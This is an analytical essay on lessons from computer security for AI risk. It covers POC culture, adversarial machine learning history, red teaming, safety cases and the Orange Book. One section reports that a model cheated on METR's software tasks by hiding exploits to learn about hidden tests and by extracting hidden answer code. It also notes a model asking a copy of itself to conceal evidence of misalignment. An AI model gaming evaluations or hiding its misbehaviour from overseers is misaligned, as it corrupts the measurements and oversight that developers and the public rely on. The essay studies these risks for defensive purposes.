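In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argued that security was the wrong field to learn from, because neural networks tolerate changes that would break an ordinary program. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and swapping two neighbouring layers does little damage. Researchers can train copies of a model on two different tasks, record how the weights change, and add both changes to the original to get a model that is good at both. Doubling the size of a model or its training data usually causes no problems. Security systems are more delicate. A well-designed system adds random text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password don't have the same hash. If a programmer adds the salt after hashing instead, the salt is nearly useless.

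This is a good reason not to assume that intuitions from security carry over. But Pope's examples are changes that engineers make at random or in the hope of an improvement, so they don't show how a network performs when someone looks for the change that will break it. Pope acknowledged that ChatGPT behaved as intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. Coral's one-kilobyte program has the same combination of strength and weakness.

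Pope's second argument, about who searches for flaws, is harder to answer. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. If a training method gives an AI acceptable values 99 times out of 100, that rate will hold, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, does not look for ways around the method. Users may attack a chatbot, but Pope saw no sign that ChatGPT was trying to jailbreak itself. He accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but one that does not yet exist cannot sabotage the research intended to prevent it. He wanted developers to avoid creating hostile intelligences, and noted that Yudkowsky wanted this too but thought it much harder.

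*AI safety mindset*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital, also argued that configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial strains designers in a similar way to defending against an intelligent attacker. Both sides can therefore agree that no adversary exists at the start of training, but they disagree about how easily training produces one.

Pope's figure of 99 per cent was for training runs. If 99 runs in 100 produce an AI with good values, a developer who trains one model takes a 1 per cent risk, and using the model more often doesn't increase it. If the figure instead meant that a model behaves well in 99 situations out of 100, failures would be certain in ordinary use, and anyone who wanted to find one could. Even so, a 1 per cent risk that would be trivial for a shopping website could be unacceptable for a system whose failure nobody could reverse.

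He also denied that good values require perfect resistance to attack. Extreme pain or starvation could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI that knew its own weaknesses might do the same. Pope tested this idea on GPT-4 with an imaginary case involving a hospital with cameras. In roughly 20 per cent of replies, the model said it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it turned them off about half the time and almost always said it would alert staff. The result suggests that a model can recognise an attack and describe a sensible response, but it is weak evidence of a working defence, because an attacker who fails half the time can try again.

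### Must someone demonstrate the flaw first?

Other critics accepted security as a guide but thought that alignment researchers had missed an important part of its culture. Many working security researchers follow the rule "POC or GTFO", a rude way of telling people to produce a *proof of concept* (a working demonstration of the attack) or go away. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, by the pseudonymous writer lc, recommended the rule to people who worry about AI. ("Wordcelism" is slang for being better with words than with practical things.) The post's main argument was that people remember the companies that suffered a breach and forget the many that did not, so a person who predicts enough disasters will eventually look like a prophet. lc would therefore give credit only once someone had demonstrated a failure, preferably in a product people use and at least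 in a toy program.

Supporters of the rule illustrate it with two hardware flaws. Meltdown, which affected Intel processors, came with a demonstration that read passwords out of another program's memory, and supporters think such demonstrations forced Intel to take the flaw seriously. Rowhammer lets a program corrupt data in neighbouring parts of a memory chip, but its demonstrations were slow and difficult, and supporters think people were right to worry about it less. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint that a recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relied on vague theory, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence.

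Actual security practice is less strict than the rule. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once fixed several bugs that caused crashes. Some of the crashes showed signs of memory corruption, and the developers presumed that with enough effort an attacker could use at least some of them to run their own code. Although the developers had no exploit, they treated the crashes as vulnerabilities, gave the fix high priority and kept the details private until it was ready.

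Defenders of lc's position can reasonably answer that other people's proofs of concept justified Mozilla's caution in this example. Security researchers have turned memory corruption into working attacks thousands of times, so Mozilla was relying on a long record of similar cases. Alignment researchers had no such record in 2023, when much of this debate took place, and they disagreed about which failures to expect.

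The rule also works better for some claims than for others. It is fair to ask someone who says that a program has a particular flaw to demonstrate it. But if the program's owner says that it has no serious flaws, the owner has made the bold claim, and a sceptic can doubt it without naming a flaw. People on both sides of the AI debate sometimes make bold claims that need evidence, such as a confident forecast of catastrophe by a particular route or a confident assurance that a new kind of system is safe.

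Researchers can't always wait for a demonstration before working on a threat. MIRI's example was post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes that a future quantum computer could not break. Cryptographers held a conference on it in 2006, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer factoring 15 into 3 × 5. A commenter on *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* did not want anyone to build a misaligned superintelligence as a proof of concept. The same commenter thought that the field had improved by relying more on experiments, and proposed a gentler rule that people should either demonstrate the problem or admit that they're unsure. This seems right, and MIRI had said something similar in 2013, when it warned against "being infinitely skeptical" and recommended thinking in probabilities.

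*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to his 2017 dialogue, argued that the mindset is most important for a very new kind of system, whose builders must invent their own best practices. A reader who had worked as a consultant on fraud prevention questioned whether firms need so much caution. Financial companies lose some money to fraud every year, take moderate precautions and decline the elaborate ones that their security experts would like. The losses are a small part of their costs, and the financial system has not collapsed. PayPal did not expect fraud to be a problem when it started, and it succeeded largely because it learned to fight it. These cases are evidence against the idea that builders must have the right attitude from the first day or fail. But a bank can refund a customer and improve its checks, and its experience is less relevant to AI if the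 worst AI failures would leave no time to do the same.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did in its tests

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the attacks came from the model itself, whereas Pope could reasonably say in 2023 that the attacks on a chatbot came from its users. METR tested the model on its standard set of software tasks and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallowed, to get a better result. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

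The cheating made the model's capability very difficult to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

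| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the estimates a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

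These results strongly support the claim that a capable optimiser finds possibilities its designers overlooked. METR's staff had designed the tasks and tried to keep the answers hidden, but the model found ways to reach them. The results also give good support to the comparison with an attack, since extracting hidden source code is a breach of confidentiality by any ordinary definition. The Hugging Face break-in went further the following month. Pope's point about users no longer holds in general, because METR had asked for solutions to programming problems, and the model itself looked for the weaknesses.

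The evaluation does not refute his argument about training, because it did not show how the model came to cheat or that gradient descent had worked against an attempt to align it. METR thought that the wording of prompts and task instructions could affect the rate of cheating, so some of it may reflect how testers described the task. A model can also cheat for a better score without having any aim beyond the test. Someone who believes that developers can train models to have good values could treat the cheating as a defect to correct, like rudeness or invented facts.

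It is still unclear whether safeguards that hold on average are enough. They were not enough in this test, because the cheating that METR caught spoiled the measurement. But METR noticed the problem, published it and turned to other evidence, so the damage was easy to contain. This question matters most for failures that nobody notices in time or can repair afterwards, and we can learn little about those from a set of coding tasks.

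METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had not penalized the model in training for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, so the model was less likely to have learned to disguise its intentions there. OpenAI had also monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about the incidents it found. METR reasoned that if crude misconduct came to light, systematic power-seeking probably would too. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR said their review did not change its conclusions.

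The reassurance may not last. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Selection could produce the same effect without any plan. Suppose that a developer trains 100 candidate models, of which 90 misbehave openly, nine are sound and one misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is watching. A test that rejects the 90 raises the proportion of sound models from 9 to 90 per cent, but it also raises the proportion of deceptive ones from 1 to 10 per cent, and it cannot detect the faults that remain. A rule of acting only after misbehaviour has been demonstrated would give no warning in this case, because the deceptive model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched. METR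 concluded that testing a model before release cannot settle the matter, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

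## Did newcomers to AI risk ignore earlier security work?

Computer security specialists were looking for hidden faults in other people's systems decades before anyone tested a language model for cheating. Some of them think newcomers to AI risk have paid too little attention to this experience. CISA's 2024 article *AI Red Teaming* gently advised people who evaluate AI to "avoid reinventing the wheel" and to learn from more than forty years of software testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) was blunter, describing a "critical disconnect" between established cybersecurity practice and the way people test AI.

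This criticism is truer of some newcomers than of others. There is good evidence that deep learning researchers rediscovered attacks that security researchers had already published. People who probe chatbots for harmful answers took the name "red teaming" from computer security but left out much of the practice. Security specialists, however, were also slow to take an interest in AI. AI companies have also borrowed the term "safety case", but from safety engineering, which is used for nuclear plants and aircraft, so misusing it is weak evidence that someone doesn't know computer security.

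### Attacks on spam filters

*Adversarial machine learning* is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Many researchers date it to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), call this dating the main misconception about the field. They trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, worked out how spammers could get past filters that learn from examples.

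These filters were linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if word i appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that "pills" has a weight of 4 and "cheap" a weight of 2, and that the filter blocks anything above 3. An advertisement for cheap pills scores 6. The spammer can misspell "pills" so that the filter doesn't recognise it, which lowers the score to 2. Or she can leave the advertisement alone and add "meeting" and "regards", which occur mostly in honest mail and have weights of −2 and −1.5. The score falls to 2.5, and a reader can still see what is for sale.

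The attack that needs the fewest changes starts with the words that have the largest weights, positive or negative. Before 2010, defenders therefore proposed spreading the weights more evenly. If no word could move the total by more than 0.5, a spammer who had to lower it by 3 would need at least six changes. Dalvi and colleagues proposed another defence, a filter that simulated the spammer's changes, retrained on the results and repeated the process.

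In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning is suitable where someone wants it to fail. They distinguished attacks on a finished system, such as the disguised advertisement, from attacks on the data used to train it. Nelson and colleagues soon demonstrated an attack on training data in which a spammer sends junk mail full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate messages.

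This work was not obscure. NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on the subject in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* followed with a special issue. The researchers had also watched real opponents adapt. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where filters couldn't read it. When filters began extracting the text, spammers added random noise to the pictures, which made them look like the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

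### What deep learning researchers missed

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, complained that recent papers on neural networks left out this research, even though Barreno and colleagues' scheme was broad enough to cover adversarial examples. Their 2020 survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, added that the newer papers "seem unaware" of the older ones and overlook threat modelling in particular.

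The loss of threat modelling had practical consequences. After 2014, researchers typically looked for the smallest change to an image that would fool a network. This is a sensible way to study a network's sensitivity, but an attacker seldom needs the smallest change. Someone disguising a virus can alter the file heavily, as long as it still runs. Biggio and Roli describe several defences that researchers designed against the smallest changes and that failed when Carlini and Wagner tried stronger attacks. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a system against attacks of increasing strength and plotting how its accuracy falls. A classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may be less accurate under attack.

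A defence called distillation failed in a way that researchers could have predicted from earlier work. It obscured the network's gradient, which attackers use to find the small changes to an input that will affect the output most. An attacker can get around this by training a substitute model on similar data, finding inputs that fool it, and trying them on the real target. Biggio and his collaborators had published this method in 2013, and deep learning researchers later rediscovered it. They also began to retrain networks on simulated attacks, which is similar to what Dalvi and colleagues had done in 2004.

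The extent of the neglect is harder to establish. Serban and colleagues claim that earlier work was neglected but do not count citations. In support they cite Biggio and Roli, who had an interest in the matter because some of the neglected papers were their own. Biggio and Roli list eleven papers that implicitly accept the 2014 date, at a time when more than 150 papers on the subject had appeared in two years. They class eight of the eleven as computer security papers, so if they are right, some of the people who forgot the earlier security work were security researchers.

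The newer papers did more than repeat the old ones. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what a network had learned rather than to attack it, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network relabel it. They expected the object or its background to look noticeably different. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two teams' findings as a "parallel discovery". Serban and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers had generally studied security systems, such as spam and virus filters, while later ones studied the security of machine learning in any application.

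The older literature could also mislead. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear classifier. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past the detector, and they supposed that the classifier's complexity protected it. Biggio's team then defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, with an attack that followed the classifier's gradient. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that detectors like their own were vulnerable. A deep learning researcher who had read the whole literature at the start of 2013 might have concluded that neural networks were fairly safe.

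### How red teaming changed its meaning

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Military red teams also began to argue against their own side's assumptions. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing opinion. The US Army later taught similar methods to officers at Fort Leavenworth.

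The National Security Agency applied red teaming to computers in the 1980s, having independent teams play the attacker against classified systems. After the September 2001 attacks, these exercises grew to include entering buildings and deceiving staff. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a red team in this sense tests whether an organisation, including the people defending its systems, can detect a staged attack and respond to it.

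According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. That may be a slight exaggeration, since *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, dates the idea of an "AI red team" to several years earlier. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. By then, red teaming an AI often meant typing prompts into a language model to see whether it would produce something harmful. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs. It also notes that the narrow definition leaves out AI systems that are not language models.

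The email assistant described earlier shows the difference. An AI red teamer might ask it in a hundred ways to write a fraudulent letter and record how often it refuses. A security red team would start with an adversary, such as a thief who wants the owner's invoices, and try whatever seemed easiest. That might mean hiding instructions in an email to the assistant, guessing the owner's password, or phoning her and pretending to be from technical support. The team would also want to know whether anybody noticed the attack.

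Security specialists had also changed the meaning of "red teaming", so its changed meaning in AI doesn't prove that newcomers were ignorant of earlier security work. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming began as a way of questioning plans, and that cybersecurity had already "coopted" it as a purely adversarial exercise. They want AI red teams to start before anyone builds the system, to include lawyers and managers, and to ask whether the problem needs AI at all. CISA defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of a system's safety and security, which doesn't require anyone to imitate an attacker. Because definitions vary so much, the public learns very little from a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model until the company describes what the testers did.

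Feffer, Sinha and colleagues took up this problem in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), whose subtitle asks whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre looks protective but does little to protect anyone. They noted that regulators and practitioners had made red teaming a key part of their plans while significant questions remained about what it was. Majumdar and colleagues report a related worry that some red teaming is a performance. Better definitions would not remove the further difficulty that a system may change after it is tested. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose is to find existing weaknesses and then fix them. He said "we're just chasing the past" if developers keep changing the system.

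### Two groups that seldom read each other

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about what AI red teams leave out. It compares the stages of an attack covered in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported any work before the engagement, when a security team agrees with its host on targets, limits and legal protection. Nor did any report scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities in the usual way, or exploiting its ordinary software. All 99 described an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 security papers did.

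Sinha and colleagues think this division leaves both groups poorly prepared, because a chatbot or a self-driving car is one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target the weakest part. They criticise jailbreak researchers for pursuing small improvements in success rates without asking whether the attacker could find the same information with a web search. They also point out that security teams have large, well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while many AI tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains.

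The comparison covers only published work, and companies may do much more in private. Some of the missing stages would make little sense for an academic who downloads an open model and attacks it on her own computer, since she has no host to negotiate with and no network to scan. Six of the seven people who wrote the underlying review also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two publications aren't independent evidence. Still, the complete absence of these stages from 99 papers is hard to explain by chance, and it fits the complaint that AI testers examine the model and forget the system around it.

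The comparison is at least as awkward for computer security specialists. By 2025, companies had used machine learning in their products for many years, and spam filters had used it for more than two decades. If the red teams in 69 papers never attacked an AI component, they were neglecting a growing part of the systems they were supposed to test.

### What happened to the safety case

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, instead accuse AI companies of keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its content. Their main example is the *safety case*, traditionally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators often rely on one when deciding whether to approve a system.

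In the traditional scheme, engineers don't set the standard for "acceptably" alone. Khlaaf and Myers West take their history from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, which he thought comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He believed that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and society should decide how much to tolerate.

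Engineers then turn the tolerable risk into a target for each safety system. Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in a chemical plant once a year, and the public would tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail no more than once in 5,000 times, or 0.02 per cent. Industry grades such requirements on a scale called Safety Integrity Levels.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
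|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The shutdown system needs to meet SIL 3. The safety case has to show that it does, using methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

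Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have changed this in several ways. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company sets a "robustness target" on the basis of a safety case, but the target should exist before anyone argues that the system meets it. The framework also lists the safety case among the measures that reduce risk, when a safety case should assess whether those measures are sufficient. A company may undertake to show that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating what probability of one would be acceptable. Companies also offer red teaming instead of fault trees and similar methods, but Khlaaf and Myers West consider it too poorly defined to replace them.

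They worry most about military buyers. An officer responsible for a weapon's safety knows what a safety case should contain, and may assume that any document called one meets the usual standard. They also reject the suggestion that AI needs a new kind of safety case because the old kind encourages people to look only for favourable evidence. They say safety engineers recognised that danger long ago and dealt with it by adding "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false.

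The point about order is strong. A company that derives its safety target from its own argument can always arrange to meet it, and nobody outside the company has agreed to the risk. The complaint about vague claims is also fair. But the traditional method might not work even if companies followed it faithfully. A failure rate of one in 5,000 makes sense for a valve that sticks at a steady rate, but an adversary who learns from each attempt can turn a rare failure into a reliable one. Khlaaf and Myers West also insist that safety can be assessed only for a particular use, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. They would answer that this is a good reason not to put such a model in charge of selecting targets, and they seem right about that decision. Their approach is less helpful to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

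Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed claims about models undermining their developers' controls, which they regarded as speculative and impossible to verify. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 makes it hard to call the hazard imaginary, though nobody has yet reliably quantified it. Khlaaf and Myers West mostly judge AI companies by the standards of nuclear and military safety engineering. If they are right, the companies neglected a different field from the one Biggio and Roli had in mind.

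### The newcomers' defence

Many people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI drew openly on computer security. MIRI, the 2018 report on malicious use and RAND all did so, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report titled *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. It would be unfair to say these people had never heard of computer security, although people can borrow a framework without understanding how well it worked in its original setting.

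Another defence of the newcomers is that some older security methods don't fit AI. Sinha and colleagues favour merging AI and cybersecurity red teams, but they concede that AI differs from ordinary software in several ways. A programmer can usually find out why a program failed by reading its source code, but can learn very little from a neural network's millions of numbers. Ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from a specific mistake, such as a badly set permission, while a model's failures may depend on rare combinations of data that no one thought to test. The harms also differ. A team testing whether a chatbot could help make a weapon needs a chemist or a virologist, and people who spend their days provoking a model into producing disturbing material may need psychological support.

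Some people conclude from such differences that AI red teaming should remain a separate discipline, because putting it under cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and household devices when each was new, and that attackers ignore the boundary between AI and software. Their reply is convincing for an AI product that thieves want to break into. It is less convincing when the software itself is the adversary. For that case, they suggest using security's methods for dealing with disloyal insiders. In 2025 they thought misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk so far, but later events have made that judgement out of date.

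Another defence of the newcomers is that security specialists were hard to recruit, as Open Philanthropy found. This helps to explain why organisations concerned with AI risk had so few people with experience of security work, but it doesn't excuse researchers who could have read the published work for free.

### What the publication data can show

No published count of citations or co-authors seems to settle how far AI risk researchers ignored computer security. The closest study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), examines the division between AI safety and AI ethics instead. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with either subject. Among authors with at least two papers, about 83 per cent of co-authorships were within one of the two groups, and 5 per cent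 of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between them.

The data don't show that safety researchers are equally cut off from security researchers, because only one of the twelve conferences concentrates on secure machine learning and none is a general computer security conference. Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of ignorance, since a person can learn a great deal from a field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

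Roytburg and Miller inadvertently provide one small piece of evidence when they describe AI security as a related field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems. That order is backwards for adversarial machine learning, whose main ideas were published well before 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out the technical agenda from which Roytburg and Miller derive much of the field.

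Other surveys offer even less direct evidence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which words occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters, one of which reflects a growing recognition of cybersecurity. But a paper can mention cybersecurity in its abstract without making any use of it. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research had increased significantly since 2015 and that work on concrete policies was severely lacking. If few safety researchers were studying policy, presumably even fewer were studying the history of computer security policy.

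A better test would count how often AI safety papers cite work from the main security conferences, and compare this with how often they cite other parts of computer science. It would also have to check whether they cite the security work relevant to their problem, because a researcher could regularly cite a famous encryption paper and still not know that Barreno and colleagues had already classified the attack they are discussing.

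### Ignorance and insularity

The charge of ignoring security work is narrower than the common complaint that AI safety researchers keep too much to themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that has built its own training programmes, funding sources and places to publish, notably the forum LessWrong. Many of its members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

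Speed is one reason the researchers work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But a group that mostly reviews its own work may mistake agreement for truth. The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which a small circle of committed scientists read too much into what the animals did. It also reports that language-processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers who study the inner workings of models and "reinvent" existing methods. This resembles what Biggio and Roli said about attacks on neural networks, but the neglected field here is language processing, and the article makes no such claim about computer security.

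Insularity and ignorance of security don't always go together. MIRI worked largely outside academic publishing, yet it quoted a pioneer of military computer security in 2013. The mainstream deep learning researchers who overlooked Dalvi and Barreno published at their field's leading conferences. Reviewers did not correct the omission, perhaps because they had not read the older papers either. Sending more AI safety research to such conferences would expose it to wider criticism, but would help with this problem only if some reviewers knew computer security.

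## Can testing and certification make AI trustworthy?

Governments and AI companies increasingly rely on outside tests to show that a model is safe enough to release. The US government tried something similar with computers in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) began to examine commercial products and certify those that passed. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, reviewed this history in *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing* in 2025. His review was part of a research programme, described in Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, that also includes a study of aircraft testing. Baker called standards backed by tests the closest thing we have to an answer to computer insecurity, but "at best a partial success". He thought that the failures reflected wider problems of politics and policy, and that AI standards might succeed or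 fail for similar reasons. The details largely support his view, although testing also has limits that no change of policy could remove.

### From locked vaults to the Orange Book

The problem began with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once. Until then, the armed forces had protected secrets by keeping the computers that held them in locked vaults. Steven Lipner, who commented on drafts of the government's later criteria, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified missions and a few secret ones. By 1970 it wanted to plan both on the same mainframes, which people without security clearance would also use.

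The Defense Department had already asked a task force under Willis Ware of RAND to study such systems. The group met from 1967 to 1969 and concluded that no existing technology could protect secrets from uncleared users of a shared machine. It also doubted that ordinary commercial software would do so. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the group's report recommended regular attempts to break into a system, some by outsiders. But the government classified the report, so few people outside defence could read it.

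In 1972 an Air Force panel under James Anderson (not Ross Anderson, the Cambridge engineer) proposed a solution called a *reference monitor*. This is the part of a system that decides whether a user or program may have access to a piece of information. It has to meet three requirements:

1. It checks every attempt at access against a security policy.
2. It protects itself from tampering.
3. It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

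A guard at the door of an archive must meet similar requirements. There must be no other way in, visitors must be unable to overpower him, and his instructions must be short enough to check for mistakes. The panel estimated that the lack of such systems cost $100 million a year. It assumed that once researchers had finished their work, the government would publish a specification and suppliers would build systems that met it. Lipner finds the panel surprisingly silent about computer companies that sold to a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

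The Air Force never fully funded the main project to build such a system, and the project collapsed in 1976. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then led a change of strategy. The government would publish criteria, and companies would submit their existing products for evaluation. In 1981 the Defense Department set up an evaluation centre at the NSA. Its deputy director was Roger Schell, who later gave MIRI historical examples of long-term security research. In August 1983 the centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

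The Orange Book graded products on a single scale. The table gives the main addition at each class and the number of evaluations the centre completed from 1984 to 1998, according to Lipner.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each individual does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
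| B2 | A search for hidden channels, and severe penetration testing | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The main step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. In a B1 system, the computer enforces the government's classification whatever the owner wants, so a program that handles Secret data cannot copy it into a file that people with a lower clearance can open. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to move quickly to the higher classes.

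Some of their colleagues wanted to let each vendor choose the requirements that suited its product. Schell objected that purchasing officers did not know how to compare security designs, so they needed one ranking that anyone could read. Four decades later, RAND gave a similar reason for its five security levels for AI companies.

### Slow tests and reluctant customers

Evaluators and vendors soon disagreed about what the criteria meant. A draft had named RACF, an IBM product that controls access to mainframes, as an example of class C2, but the evaluators gave it only C1. Two participants remember different reasons. Lipner recalls discussions about whether new files could contain remnants of deleted ones, while Schaefer recalls that IBM let customers turn off the audit records to make the system faster.

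Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, says rulings on such questions became a kind of case law. Each took weeks, months or years of proposals, comments and revisions. The rulings usually added requirements, and people called this growth "criteria creep". Meanwhile the vendor had to keep designing its product without knowing what the evaluators would accept, and a wrong guess could be extremely expensive to correct. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little at those levels. Vendors hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were useless to the developers.

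A security evaluation could take two or three years, according to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. If a company released a new version every six months and the evaluation took two and a half years, its certificate would describe a product five versions old. Some vendors gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited. The Defense Department had hoped that a common standard would enlarge the market for secure computers and lower prices. Since the certified products were always out of date, the market stayed small and prices stayed high.

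Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, blamed the Orange Book's commercial failure on expensive testing, which only a few laboratories controlled, and on ratings that did not suit civilian buyers. Taxpayers paid the evaluators and the centre charged vendors nothing, but testing was still expensive for vendors because they had to pay for the extra staff, documents, redesigns and delay.

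Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations in fifteen years, or about five a year, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Fifteen were at B2 or above. The government tried to increase demand with a policy called "C2 by '92", which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations reached 17 in 1994, but by then the centre had largely given up on the higher classes, which had been the purpose of the scheme.

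Buyers had little use for what those classes offered. Schaefer had seen the problem in the 1960s with ADEPT-50, an early system for handling secrets. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened that session, and restricted access to people entitled to see all of those files. Users would write a document, close it, and find they could not reopen it. A later experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that similar rules made military email almost unusable. By 1990 commercial customers had shown they did not want such controls, and the manufacturer Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system for lack of a market. Schaefer could not persuade most of the centre's own managers to use the products it had certified.

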